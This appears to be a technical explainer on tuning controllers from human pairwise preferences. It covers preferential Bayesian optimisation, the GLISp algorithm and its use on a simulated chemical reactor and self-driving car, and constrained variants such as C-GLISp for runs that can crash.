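# Tuning controllers by asking people which behaviour they prefer

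## How a controller is tuned by comparing its behaviour

Preference-based controller tuning adjusts an automatic controller when nobody can, or wants to, write a numerical score for how well it works. A person watches the machine run with one set of settings, then with another, and says which run was better. An algorithm uses the answer to pick the next settings to try. Engineers have used the method on walking robots, prosthetic legs and simulated self-driving cars. Its two main parts are a statistical model of human choice, which psychologists developed, and Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure from statistics and machine learning.

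### Controllers and their settings

A controller is a program that turns measurements of a system into commands to it. In a heated room, the measurement is the air temperature and the command is how hard the boiler should work. Suppose the room is at 17 °C and the occupant wants 20 °C. If the controller reacts gently, the room takes two hours to get there. If it reacts strongly, the air reaches 20 °C in twenty-five minutes, but by then the radiators are so hot that the temperature rises to 23 °C before falling back. The controller's settings are the adjustable numbers that determine which of these happens. A run is one experiment with fixed settings, and a trajectory is the record of temperatures and commands during that run.

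The closed-loop behaviour is what the room does while the controller acts on it and reacts to the result. Nobody can predict this from the controller alone, because the same program may overshoot badly in a house with heavy iron radiators and work well with a fan heater. Tuning therefore needs experiments, or at least a good simulation.

The most widely used controller in industry is the PID controller. It computes its command from the error, the gap between the target and the measurement, by adding three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far (the integral) and one to the speed at which the error is changing (the derivative). With the proportional term alone, a heater weakens as the room warms, and the temperature settles slightly short of the target. The integral term keeps growing while any shortfall remains, so it closes the gap, but it can push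 the temperature past the target. The derivative term reduces the heating when the temperature is rising fast. Each term has a multiplier, called its gain, and these three gains are the settings to tune.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the system to plan ahead. At every step, the controller searches for the sequence of commands that would work best over a short horizon, such as the next hour. It applies only the first command, then measures again and repeats the search. It can also respect hard limits, such as a maximum radiator temperature. The best sequence is the one that minimises a built-in objective, usually a weighted sum of penalties for error and effort. The controller's settings include these weights and the length of the horizon. Engineers use the objective to get the behaviour they want, changing the weights until the closed-loop behaviour looks right.

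### Tuning against a written score

Engineers still do much of this tuning by hand, through experience and trial and error. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, review an automatic alternative, Bayesian optimization, and 110 studies that tried it on real hardware. The engineer first writes a formula that turns a trajectory into a single number, called the cost. The algorithm treats the cost as an unknown function of the settings and looks for its lowest point in as few runs as possible.

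After each run, the optimizer fits a surrogate, a function that approximates the unknown one. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and it gives a predicted cost μ and an uncertainty σ for any untried settings. A formula called the acquisition rule then picks the next settings, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones. One of the simplest rules picks the settings with the lowest value of μ − βσ. A small β keeps the search close to settings that already work, while a large β moves it to regions where the predictions are more uncertain.

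As an illustration, Stenger and colleagues tune a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They fix three of its four gains and search for the fourth between −10 and −2. Each run lasts thirty seconds and includes three sudden jumps in the cart's target position, and the cost function averages weighted errors and control effort. After three random runs and ten search steps, the surrogate predicts the best gain accurately despite very noisy measurements. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to do the controlling, typically needs millions of interactions with the system. Bayesian optimisation needs only tens of runs because the controller's structure already handles the dynamics, usually leaving fewer than ten numbers to find.

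Stenger and colleagues warn that when the aim includes something like comfort, the effort may simply move from tuning the controller to tuning the formula that scores it, with a new round of optimisation after every revision. In the heated room, suppose the score is the minutes needed to reach 20 °C plus w times the degrees of overshoot, with lower scores being better. The gentle run scores 120 and the strong run scores 25 + 3w, so the strong run wins if w is below about 32 and loses if it is above. Most people could say straight away which of the two evenings they would rather have spent in the room, but hardly anyone has an opinion on whether avoiding a degree of overshoot is worth 32 minutes of waiting.

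A specification gap is a difference between what people want from a system and what its written objective or constraints specify. Some gaps are crude. Stenger and colleagues note that if the cost counts only energy, the optimal controller has all its gains at zero and does nothing. A limit on the tracking error prevents this, but the designer has to think of adding it. Other gaps are harder to foresee. In a user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short animations of robot movements, each shown with its numerical score. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the lower-scoring movement, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

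### The loop with a person in it

Preferential Bayesian optimisation keeps the surrogate and the acquisition rule and drops the formula. It assumes that some unstated score, the latent objective, lies behind the choices of the person who judges the runs (the rater), and it tries to find the settings where that score is highest. One round goes like this:

1. The controller drives the system once with settings A and once with settings B.
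2. The rater watches both runs and says which was better. Some versions also accept a tie.
3. The algorithm adds this pairwise comparison to the earlier ones and refits the surrogate of the latent objective.
4. The acquisition rule proposes the next settings to compare.
5. The loop repeats until the budget of experiments runs out or the rater is content.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of comparison: between two new runs, between a new run and the previous one, and between a new run and the best one so far. Reusing an old run halves the number of experiments per comparison, but the rater then has to rely on memory or a recording.

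### From choices to a hidden score

The loop has to turn answers like "A was better" into a curve over the settings. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in his 1927 law of comparative judgement that a noisy hidden scale underlies people's choices. Chu and Ghahramani's *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005) combined this idea with the Gaussian process, and the resulting model is still the usual one.

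Write f(A) for the latent objective at settings A. The rater does not perceive f(A) exactly. The impression that run A leaves is f(A) plus a random error, which follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) with standard deviation σ, and the impression of run B is f(B) plus an independent error of the same size. (This σ measures the rater's inconsistency and has nothing to do with the surrogate's uncertainty above.) The rater picks whichever impression is higher. The difference between two such errors is again Gaussian, with standard deviation √2 σ, and so

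P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Statisticians call this the probit model. Suppose A has a utility of 1.0 and B of 0.5, and σ is 0.5. The gap is 0.5, the denominator about 0.71, the ratio about 0.71, and Φ of that is about 0.76. The rater picks the better run roughly three times in four. If the gap were 1.0, the figure would rise to 0.92, and halving σ would have exactly the same effect, since only the ratio matters. With two equally good runs the model predicts a coin toss.

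The logistic alternative, also called the Bradley–Terry model, follows if the errors come from a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly skewed, instead of a Gaussian. The probability becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(A) − f(B))/s)), where s acts as the noise level. With s = 1 the same gap of 0.5 gives 0.62, and with s at about 0.43 it gives 0.76 again. The two curves have nearly the same shape, but the logistic one has fatter tails, so it gives a slightly higher probability to a rater picking a much worse run.

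The algorithm learns f by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices so far by the Gaussian-process prior, which favours smooth curves. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) gives a toy case with a single setting between 0 and 1 and five comparisons: 0.2 beat 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6; 0.35 beat 0.5; and 0.8 beat 0.7. Because 0.2 won all three of its comparisons, a curve with a high point near 0.2 fits the choices well. But no chain of comparisons connects 0.8 with 0.2, so the surrogate's prediction about which of them is better comes from the smoothness assumption. When there are few comparisons, much of any such curve comes from that assumption.

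Choices between two runs are also harder to compute with than numerical scores. If scores have Gaussian noise, the algorithm can update a Gaussian process exactly with a closed formula. A choice is a yes-or-no event, and *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) explains that after even one choice, the resulting distribution is no longer a Gaussian process. Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation: find the single most probable curve, then put a Gaussian around it whose spread matches the curvature at that peak. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) proved that the true distribution is a skewed relative of the Gaussian process and concluded that the Laplace approximation is usually a very poor fit. Practice has changed little since, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*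 (2026) still describes the pairwise Gaussian process as the standard choice and uses the Laplace approximation. Sampling methods can get closer to the true distribution but need more computation. Some algorithms avoid the problem by using a surrogate that is not a Gaussian process, and GLISp is the best known of these in control. A distorted surrogate mainly risks making tuning less efficient, because the acquisition rule relies on the surrogate's uncertainties and may give the rater uninformative pairs to compare.

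### Which runs to compare next

Acquisition rules need some changes when comparisons replace scores. After a scored run, the surrogate has fairly little uncertainty about the score at those settings. A comparison shows only which of two unknown values is larger, so a lot of uncertainty remains even at settings the rater has already seen.

Always showing the rater the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict can waste comparisons, as González, Dai and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, the paper that named the method. If two settings are equally good, the outcome stays a coin toss however many times the rater judges them, so the rule would keep choosing that pair. They instead measure the surrogate's uncertainty about the probability that one setting beats the other, which shrinks with data. Another rule maximises the expected improvement in the best settings'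 average chance of winning, but they found it slow to compute and prone to settling too early. They proposed a third rule, a form of Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible curve at random from the surrogate and uses it to pick the first of the two settings. More recent work, including that of Menn and colleagues, often uses a rule called EUBO, which picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility.

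A small experiment by Brochu and colleagues shows how much the rule for choosing the next comparison matters. Five people had to find a target image among 38 computer-rendered materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. One image was always the current favourite. When the other was chosen at random, people needed 18.4 clicks on average over 50 trials. Showing the image with the most uncertain prediction from the surrogate took 17.9 clicks, and showing the one with the highest expected improvement over the favourite took 8.6. The task had a right answer, which a passenger's taste in driving does not, but the lesson that choosing by uncertainty alone is not much better than choosing at random carries over.

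Control engineers adopted these methods late. Stenger and colleagues date the first use of Bayesian optimisation on robot hardware to 2007, for the gait of a walking robot. The early hardware uses they cite for preferential Bayesian optimisation, on a powered prosthetic leg and a surgical system, are from 2017 and 2018.

### Whether comparing is easier than rating

The approach assumes that people are better at comparing behaviours than at rating them. Brochu and colleagues give the usual reasons: people score the same behaviour differently, a rater's scale drifts over a session, and early examples anchor later ratings. Even after training, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), the scale can vary substantially between participants, and even for one participant on different days.

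These reasons are plausible, but they have less support than the field's confident tone suggests. Both Brochu's tutorial and González and colleagues rely on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory of 1979, which describes how people choose between risky options by comparing outcomes with a starting point. That is quite different from watching a robot walk twice and choosing the better walk. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) is more careful, saying that comparisons are popular because researchers assume they are easier. Stenger and colleagues are also more careful, writing only that rating is "expected to be a lot harder".

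Comparing has been tested directly against rating, mostly with images and animations. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions fitted pictures. When the ratings were converted into comparisons, any two people agreed 85% of the time on average. When people compared captions directly, they agreed 95% of the time if the captions belonged to different pictures and 90% if they belonged to the same one. The 95% overstates the benefit of comparing, because many of those pairs were easy. Their reference scores differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, against 1.16 for captions that shared a picture. A comparison took about 9.5 seconds and a rating 10.2. According to the abstract, comparisons were faster, but the advantage was not significant in the paper's own analysis, and three of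 the eight people were slower at comparing captions across pictures than at rating.

In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging computer-generated gestures finished each page about six seconds sooner when they compared than when they rated. The two methods led to very similar results, so comparisons did not seem to uncover much that ratings missed. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found that people clearly preferred the ranking built from their own comparisons to those built from their ratings. However, comparing every item with every other took longer overall than rating, since ten items make 45 pairs. An algorithm that chooses its pairs well avoids most of that extra time.

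A comparison gives a single bit of information, whereas a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. But *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that scores were often much noisier across a variety of tasks, and that comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their own noise was low enough. So neither format is better in general. When tuning a controller, every comparison takes at least one new run of a physical machine, so the few seconds a person saves by comparing rather than scoring hardly matter. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that tuning from comparisons alone can take many runs, because each comparison carries much less information than a numerical measurement. The case for comparisons is strongest where there is no trustworthy numerical measure of the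 controller's behaviour.

### What a comparison leaves out

A rater who barely prefers A gives the same answer as one who loved A and hated B. The probit model recovers some of the strength of a preference indirectly, from how reliably one run beats another, but it can't distinguish how much a rater cares about a difference from how reliably they notice it. Someone who always notices a trivial difference in noise and picks the quieter run produces the same data as someone who finds the noise unbearable.

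The answer also doesn't include a reason. The rater may have rejected a run for a jerk at the start or for its slowness at the end, and the algorithm has to infer which from further comparisons. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) found that evaluators comparing videos of robots at work chose more accurately when they also had to write down their reasons, but the standard surrogate doesn't use written explanations.

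The most serious omission is whether either run was acceptable, since a comparison has a winner even when both were terrible. The formula's predicted choices depend only on the difference f(A) − f(B). Adding a constant to f everywhere leaves them unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show which values of f are acceptable. Menn and colleagues point out that the standard method therefore treats a crash as an ordinary run that lost, and may keep exploring settings close to it. The rater needs a separate signal to reject a run outright as unsafe, unstable or strongly disliked.

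Finally, the model assumes that one consistent score lies behind the choices. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no function f can fit those choices, and the model has to treat the contradiction as noise. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) warns that such cycles are common. Its example is a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a fast, silent robot because it startles people. A surrogate over both settings together can represent that preference, though a model that scores speed and silence separately and adds the scores can't. True cycles, and preferences that shift with mood or fatigue, are harder to handle.

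Testing the method on real machines raises three questions. The first is whether comparisons can close a specification gap when the rater judges only what a run happens to show. The second is whether the search can try new settings while keeping harmful runs rare or ruling them out, which engineers call safe exploration. The third is how far one person's judgement can be trusted after forty runs, or when that person is judging for someone else. The same questions arise, with far more at stake, when human comparisons shape a general AI agent rather than a few controller gains.

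## A simulated chemical reactor and car tuned by one engineer's preferences

In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, the clearest test of whether comparisons can replace a written score, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) tuned model predictive controllers for a simulated chemical reactor and a simulated self-driving car. For each system, one person judged 50 runs in 49 comparisons. The researchers also tried to write a numerical score for the same job. The score they wrote for the reactor led to a controller that behaved much like the one tuned by comparisons, but they never found a score that worked for the car.

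### How GLISp turns answers into a curve

Their algorithm, GLISp, takes its name from its ingredients: global optimisation, inverse distance weighting, surrogates and preferences. Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, developed it as a simpler alternative to preferential Bayesian optimisation. It has no Gaussian process and no model of how often the rater makes mistakes. It treats the latent objective as a cost, so lower values are better, and it builds the surrogate g out of bumps, one centred on each combination of settings tested so far:

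g(x) = β₁ φ(x, x₁) + β₂ φ(x, x₂) + … + β_N φ(x, x_N)

Here x is any candidate, x₁ to x_N are the tested settings, and each weight β makes its bump a hill or a hollow. The function φ is a radial basis function, which means that its value depends only on the distance from the centre of the bump. In their own tests Bemporad and Piga used

φ(x, xᵢ) = 1 / (1 + (ε d)²)

where d is the squared distance between x and xᵢ, and a larger ε makes the bumps narrower. Because settings come in different units, GLISp first rescales each of them to run from −1 to 1.

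The rater's answers determine the weights. If she preferred run A to run B, the surrogate should be lower at A by at least a small margin σ:

g(A) ≤ g(B) − σ + slack

After a tie, the two values may differ by at most σ plus slack. The slack is the amount by which the surrogate may break the rule. Every comparison has its own, and none can be negative. GLISp then chooses the weights and slacks that minimise

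c₁ slack₁ + … + c_M slack_M + (λ/2)(β₁² + … + β_N²)

The slack terms add a penalty, weighted by c, for every broken rule, and the squared weights keep the curve from varying more than the answers require. This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise contains squares and the constraints are all linear. With a positive λ it has exactly one solution, which standard software finds quickly. *GLISp-r* (Previtali, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2022) reports that GLISp penalises a broken rule ten times as heavily if it involves the best run so far, so the curve follows the answers about that run most closely.

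To draw the search towards untested regions, GLISp uses an exploration term:

z(x) = arctan( 1 / (1/d₁² + … + 1/d_N²) )

where dᵢ is again the squared distance from x to xᵢ. The term is zero at every tested setting and rises with the distance from all of them, and the arctangent stops it from growing without limit. The acquisition rule picks the x that minimises

a(x) = g(x)/Δg − δ z(x)

where Δg is the gap between the surrogate's highest and lowest values at the tested settings, and δ sets how much exploration counts. The exploration term depends only on where the earlier runs were and takes no account of the answers. Bemporad and Piga see this as an advantage, because the search still spreads out when the surrogate is poor.

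### One update by hand

Take a controller with a single setting, already rescaled, that the rater has seen at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. She preferred 0 to −0.5, and then 0.5 to 0. Let ε be 4 and σ be 1. (Zhu and colleagues used a σ of one millionth, but the acquisition rule divides by Δg, so the size of the margin makes no difference here.)

Neighbouring settings are 0.5 apart, so d is 0.25, εd is 1 and φ is 1/2. The outer two are 1 apart, which makes φ 1/17. Each bump has a height of 1 at its own centre. The two answers require

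g(0) ≤ g(−0.5) − 1

g(0.5) ≤ g(0) − 1

and the smallest weights that satisfy both without any slack are 1.0625, 0 and −1.0625. The surrogate is a hill at −0.5 and an equally deep hollow at 0.5, and its values at the three tested settings are 1, 0 and −1.

This curve is lowest near 0.63, a little beyond the best setting so far, because the hill on the left still raises the curve slightly at 0.5. At 0.63, g is −1.02. Dividing by the Δg of 2 gives −0.51, and the exploration term is almost zero so close to a tested setting. At 1, the untested end of the range, g is −0.52 and z is 0.06, so the total is about −0.28 with the δ of 0.3 that Zhu and colleagues used. The rule picks 0.63 because its total is lower, and the rater next compares that run with the one at 0.5. The rule would pick 1 only if δ were more than 4.

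Previtali and colleagues criticise GLISp's exploration term because it can be tiny across the whole range and shrinks with every new run. GLISp therefore explores less and less, whether or not it has found the right region, and can get stuck on settings that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. The researchers' variant rescales the term and alternates between local and global search. They proved that it eventually finds the best settings, but there is no such proof for GLISp. Exploration matters more with three or five settings than in this one-setting example, because the corners of the search space lie further from any tested point.

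Slack matters when answers conflict. Suppose the rater now compared −0.5 with 0.5 and chose −0.5. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3 + total slack, so no curve can fit unless the slacks add up to at least 3, and the program looks for the best compromise. In practice, GLISp never requests that comparison, because it compares each new run only with the best one so far. Fifty runs joined by 49 such comparisons form a tree, with no loops, so some ranking of the runs always fits every answer. The rater's answers therefore can't contradict each other, however erratic she is, but a good run that loses one comparison by accident is never compared again.

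### The reactor

The reactor is a stirred tank in which a chemical reacts and gives off heat. The controller sets only the temperature of the coolant around the tank. At the start, little of the chemical has reacted, and the controller has to lower the chemical's concentration from 8.56 to 2 kmol per cubic metre.

Zhu and colleagues tuned three settings: the time between control steps (0.25 to 1.5 hours), the number of steps the controller plans ahead (4 to 40), and the logarithm of the weight that penalises changes in coolant temperature (−5 to 3). The first ten runs used random settings spread evenly over these ranges, and GLISp chose the settings for the other forty. Mengjia Zhu, the study's first author, compared each new run with the best one so far, using a window that showed curves of the concentration and the coolant temperature. Under her written guidelines, the change should take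 no more than two simulated days and end within 3% of the target, and the coolant temperature should stay within limits to save energy. In one comparison, both runs reached the target in time, and she chose the one that settled sooner and had smaller swings in coolant temperature.

For the rival method, the engineers wrote this score, in which lower is better:

duration/48 + (mean squared change in coolant temperature per step)/10 + (error in final concentration)/0.06

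The duration is in hours and the temperature in kelvin. Each term is scaled by a round number from the guidelines: 48 hours, 10 K (the largest allowed change per step), and 3% of the target concentration. They then used the score-based version of GLIS, also for 50 runs.

| | Time between steps | Steps planned ahead | Log of weight on coolant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by comparisons | 0.31 h | 26 | −1.79 |
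| Tuned by the written score | 0.25 h | 26 | −0.91 |

Both controllers have the same horizons in steps, but the one tuned by comparisons looks about eight hours ahead and the other six and a half. The other controller also penalises coolant changes more heavily. Zhu and colleagues compared the two sets of curves side by side and concluded that the controllers performed similarly. They do not report the written score for the controller tuned by comparisons, although it would have been easy to calculate.

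Like the score for the heated room, this one fixes a trade-off that hardly anyone would have an opinion on. An extra hour worsens the score as much as missing the target concentration by 0.00125 kmol per cubic metre. Adding the terms without further weights can still favour some over others. In an example with three competing objectives to minimise, Bemporad and Piga found that equal weights led to values of 0.22, 0.26 and 2.90. Getting all three to about 1.39 required weights of roughly 0.29, 0.20 and 0.52.

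The middle term also has a flaw: it averages the squared change per step, but the length of a step is one of the settings to tune. If the coolant cools steadily by 4 K an hour, half-hour steps give changes of 2 K, which square to 4, while quarter-hour steps give changes of 1 K, which square to 1. The term falls by three quarters even though the plant does nearly the same thing. Tuning by this score ended at 0.25 hours, the shortest step allowed. Short steps have other benefits, so the flaw may not be the reason, but this kind of specification gap is easy to miss in a formula and would probably not mislead a person looking at the curves.

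Both methods searched for the settings that Zhu likes best, so their rough agreement can't show that her preferences were good. One method used her answers, and the other used a score that Zhu and colleagues had fitted to her preferences over several rounds of trial and error. The comparison is a fair test of GLISp as a search method, since it did about as well from 49 comparisons as its sister algorithm did from 50 exact scores. It also shows that this goal could be written as a formula, though the study doesn't count the trial runs needed to do so. The claim that comparisons greatly reduce the effort of tuning is plausible, but no measurement supports it.

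### The car

The simulated car travels at 50 km/h behind another car, which starts 30 metres ahead and drives in a straight line at a constant 40 km/h. When the gap closes to ten metres, the simulated car has to overtake, keeping at least three metres to the side of the other car. Each run lasts 15 seconds. GLISp tuned five settings: the time between control steps, the number of steps planned ahead, the share of those steps in which the commands may still change, and two weights that penalise changes in speed and in steering.

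Zhu was again the rater, and her guidelines were longer this time:

- The controller must finish its computation within each control step.
- In its lane, the car should hold its speed and drive straight.
- While overtaking, it should keep a safe distance and avoid abrupt sideways movements, for the passengers' comfort.
- Its speed should stay close to the reference speed, and its steering should not be aggressive.

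The computation rule took priority over the engineer's other criteria. When those conflicted, she preferred the run that seemed safer to her. In one comparison, she accepted slightly rougher steering because the car in the other run swung so far sideways that it might have entered the next lane.

The winning controller takes a step every 0.085 seconds and plans 16 steps, or about 1.4 seconds, ahead. Zhu and colleagues considered its driving satisfactory. Its slowest computation took 0.0808 seconds, leaving about 4 milliseconds, or 5% of the step, to spare. They measured this in MATLAB on an ordinary laptop processor, and the computer in a real car could be slower or busier. An engineer would normally want a wider margin. The guideline for the comparisons required only that the computation take less time than the step, so a 5% margin passed just as a 50% margin would have, and the comparisons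 could select a controller with this little time to spare.

The computation rule also conflicts with an assumption behind the surrogate. Previtali and colleagues show that a continuous latent objective is sure to exist if the rater can compare any two runs and her preferences are free of cycles and continuous: if she prefers A to B, she must also prefer A to any settings close enough to B. An absolute rule breaks this last condition. An excellent controller that needs 0.086 seconds in a 0.085-second step loses to a mediocre one that meets the rule comfortably, while a nearly identical excellent controller that needs 0.084 seconds beats the mediocre one. The rater's preferences change abruptly at 0.085 seconds, but GLISp approximates them with a smooth curve, and the controller it found is 4 milliseconds from that limit.

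Zhu and colleagues report that several attempts to write a score for the car by trial and error failed. They don't say how many attempts they made or what went wrong, so the failures are better evidence that writing such a score takes a lot of work than that it is impossible. They also mention using a path planner to supply an ideal path, then scoring the car by how far it strays from that path. They expected this to be slow and to need heavy computation.

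### What the comparisons replaced

Neither case independently tests the method on a problem that needs human comparisons. The reactor result could be checked against a score, but the tuning could have used that score instead of comparisons. The car had no such score, so its result was judged only by eye, by the people who had tuned it.

In both cases, Zhu rated runs using guidelines that listed what to look at and, for the car, what came first. The reactor's window also showed each run's duration and final concentration as numbers, and these are two of the three terms in the written score. Zhu's preferences supplied the trade-offs between the criteria, such as how much extra coolant movement to accept for a faster change. These trade-offs were the hard part of the score to write, so getting them from her preferences is a real gain. But someone still had to list the criteria in words, and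 a consideration missing from both the list and the curves on the screen was unlikely to affect the result.

The engineers had also written most of the controller's objective. GLISp adjusted only a weight or two inside it, which is a smaller task than learning the whole objective from comparisons. The surrogate also doesn't become a specification when the search is over. Bemporad and Piga show an example in which it led to the right settings although its shape was quite different from the true function's, and they warn against using it to predict preferences between arbitrary new settings. If the plant's owner later wants a concentration of 3 instead of 2, an engineer with a written score can change a number and run another automatic search, whereas tuning by comparisons requires another session with the rater.

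Because many of the criteria are measurable, it seems wasteful to give the algorithm only the rater's verdicts. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements as well. An expert names measurable quantities that ought to matter, such as a car's vertical acceleration and pitching when the aim is a comfortable ride. The algorithm learns a weight for each quantity along with the surrogate, and adds a penalty when the surrogate differs from the weighted sum. It regularly checks how well it predicts comparisons it has set aside, and adjusts the penalty accordingly. On a test function with seven variables, the average remaining error over ten repetitions was 0.28, compared with 1.90 for plain GLISp.

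This setup was close to a best case. A formula stood in for the rater, and the algorithm's weighted sum had the same form as the hidden objective, so the algorithm only had to learn the coefficients. In practice, the expert may leave something the rater cares about out of the sum. The method can then still follow the comparisons, but it is unknown how much of its advantage would remain.

### What a repeated or blind test would add

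Each result comes from a single tuning session that began with ten random runs. Another session would begin with different runs and might end with different settings. Bemporad and Piga repeated their computer experiments 20 times for this reason, which is easy when a formula replaces the human judge. Even three or four more sessions with Zhu would have shown whether her preferences consistently lead to 0.31, 26 and −1.79.

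The 49 comparisons don't show how consistent the engineer was. Repeating some of the pairs with left and right swapped would have measured this. Bemporad and Piga tested GLISp with a simulated inconsistent rater, whose hidden cost varied at random by up to 15% from one judgement to the next. The task was to weight the outputs of an image classifier. After 40 runs, GLISp reached a cost of 2,244, compared with 2,201 for the best possible weights and 2,585 for equal weights. So the method can tolerate random error of that size. A person's errors may be less random, since she might grow stricter over the session or come to favour a familiar run.

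Zhu's choices could have been biased. The window showed her the settings of both runs as well as their behaviour, she was a co-author of the study, and her two colleagues had invented the algorithm. Nothing suggests that this swayed her, but a blind test that hid the settings and origin of each run would have ruled it out. The most useful blind test would need no new runs. It would ask other engineers to choose between the two finished reactor controllers without knowing which was which.

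Using other raters would also test the claim in the study's conclusion that the method suits people with limited knowledge of MPC design. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Global and preference-based optimization using surrogate-based methods* (2024), lists two degrees in chemical engineering, so she was unusually well qualified to judge the reactor's behaviour.

The study also lacks a simple baseline, in which the same rater picks the best of 50 random runs. On average, the best of 50 random settings is in the top 2% of all those the search could have tried. With only three parameters to tune, that might be good enough. In the image-matching experiment by Brochu and colleagues, a good acquisition rule halved the number of choices compared with random selection, but Zhu and colleagues give no such figure for the reactor or the car.

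The car was tuned in a single scenario, a limitation that more raters would not fix. All 50 runs had the same straight road and the same slow car, which never braked or changed lanes. As the thesis describes it, the simulation used the same simple equations of motion that the controller used for its predictions, and the controller always received the car's exact position and heading. The rater could not judge behaviour she never saw. Replaying the final controller with a braking car ahead, or with noisy sensors, would have shown whether her preferences had led to a controller that drives well or only one that passes this particular car well.

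### GLISp and newer methods

In Bemporad and Piga's original experiments, GLISp generally came closer to the optimum than preferential Bayesian optimisation did on ten standard test functions with two to eight variables. It also needed less computing time on all ten, by between 5% and about 90%. The comparison used an early form of the Bayesian method, which relied on the Laplace approximation and chose its comparisons by expected improvement. The time saved was only seconds or minutes over a whole search, which matters little when every run occupies a real machine.

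Bayesian methods have improved since Bemporad and Piga tested GLISp in 2019. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* reports that the EUBO rule and a version of it that compares several options at once do better than the earlier methods based on Thompson sampling. Bemporad and Piga's tests don't show how GLISp would do against these rules, and neither do the tests of two of its successors. Previtali and colleagues compared theirs only with GLISp and one of its extensions, and Cercola and colleagues compared theirs only with GLISp. There is therefore good evidence that GLISp works, but very little on whether it is still the better choice.

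Like the standard Bayesian method, GLISp has no way to record that a run was unacceptable. Some settings could make a system unstable, and Zhu and colleagues advised stopping such runs early. They suggested that if both runs in a comparison were unstable, the rater could prefer the one that lasted longer. In *C-GLISp* (2021), the same three engineers also had the rater label each run as feasible or not and satisfactory or not, and tested this on an extended version of the car example.

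## Quadcopters and pendulums that can crash while being tuned

The simulated reactor and car could fail without breaking anything. On a real machine, one bad choice of settings can snap a propeller or strain a cable. Plain comparison does little to prevent the next accident, because a crash counts the same as any other run that lost. Zhu and colleagues suggested that when two runs are both unstable, the one that lasted longer should be preferred. This steers the search towards more stable settings, but it also makes an unstable run the best so far.

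C-GLISp and a newer method, CrashPBO, let the machine fail, have the rater report the failure, and steer the search away from similar settings. SafeOpt, which uses numerical scores, tries to avoid failures altogether by running only settings that its surrogate predicts are safe.

### Separate labels for failed and poor runs

Besides the usual comparison with the best run so far, *C-GLISp* uses labels for whether a run was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. A run is infeasible if, for example, the system becomes unstable or the controller cannot compute its commands in time. An unsatisfactory run may have worked, but not well enough.

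The algorithm uses these labels to estimate how likely untried settings are to be feasible. It counts every feasible run as 1 and every infeasible run as 0, then takes a weighted average in which nearby runs count most:

F(x) = (w₁F₁ + … + w_N F_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N), where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²) / dᵢ²

Here Fᵢ is the label of run i, and dᵢ is again the squared distance between that run's settings and x. S(x) is the same average for the satisfactory label.

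Suppose a controller has one setting, and it worked at 0 and failed at 1. F, the estimated probability that a setting works, is 0.99 at 0.25, 0.85 at 0.4, 0.5 at 0.5 and 0.15 at 0.6. The estimated boundary is halfway between the two runs, wherever the real one is. If the controller actually becomes unstable at 0.3, the algorithm will still give 0.4 an 85% chance of working until a run near there fails. Before any run has failed, F is 1 everywhere, even far from anything the rater has seen, so the labels give no protection against the first failure.

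C-GLISp adds two penalties to GLISp's acquisition rule, so that it looks for the settings with the lowest value of

a(x) = g(x)/Δg − δ z(x) + δ_F (1 − F(x)) + δ_S (1 − S(x))

The first two terms are GLISp's rescaled surrogate and its exploration term. C-GLISp modifies the exploration term to push early runs further from the current best. The weights δ_F and δ_S determine how strongly the search avoids settings that look infeasible or unsatisfactory, and by default infeasibility counts twice as much as unsatisfactory performance.

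With few runs, the estimates F and S can be badly wrong, and a large penalty could rule out good settings. The algorithm therefore adjusts each weight to the quality of its estimate. It hides each run in turn, predicts its label from the others, and combines the errors into

r = √( (sum of squared errors) / (N − 1) )

with r capped at 1. It then multiplies the default weight by 1 − r. Suppose one of ten runs has failed. When the algorithm hides that run, the other nine all predict success, so the error is 1 and r is at least √(1/9), or 0.33. The penalty drops to two thirds of its default or less, just after the rater has seen something go wrong. This makes sense for finding good settings quickly, but a safety engineer would probably want the opposite.

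### More feasible answers, further from the best

The main tests of C-GLISp used three two-variable problems, with a formula in place of the rater. In the hardest problem, the best point overall lay outside the feasible region. Each method had 100 attempts of 100 evaluations each. C-GLISp ended at a feasible point in 96 attempts, GLISp in 66, and an early form of preferential Bayesian optimisation in 33.

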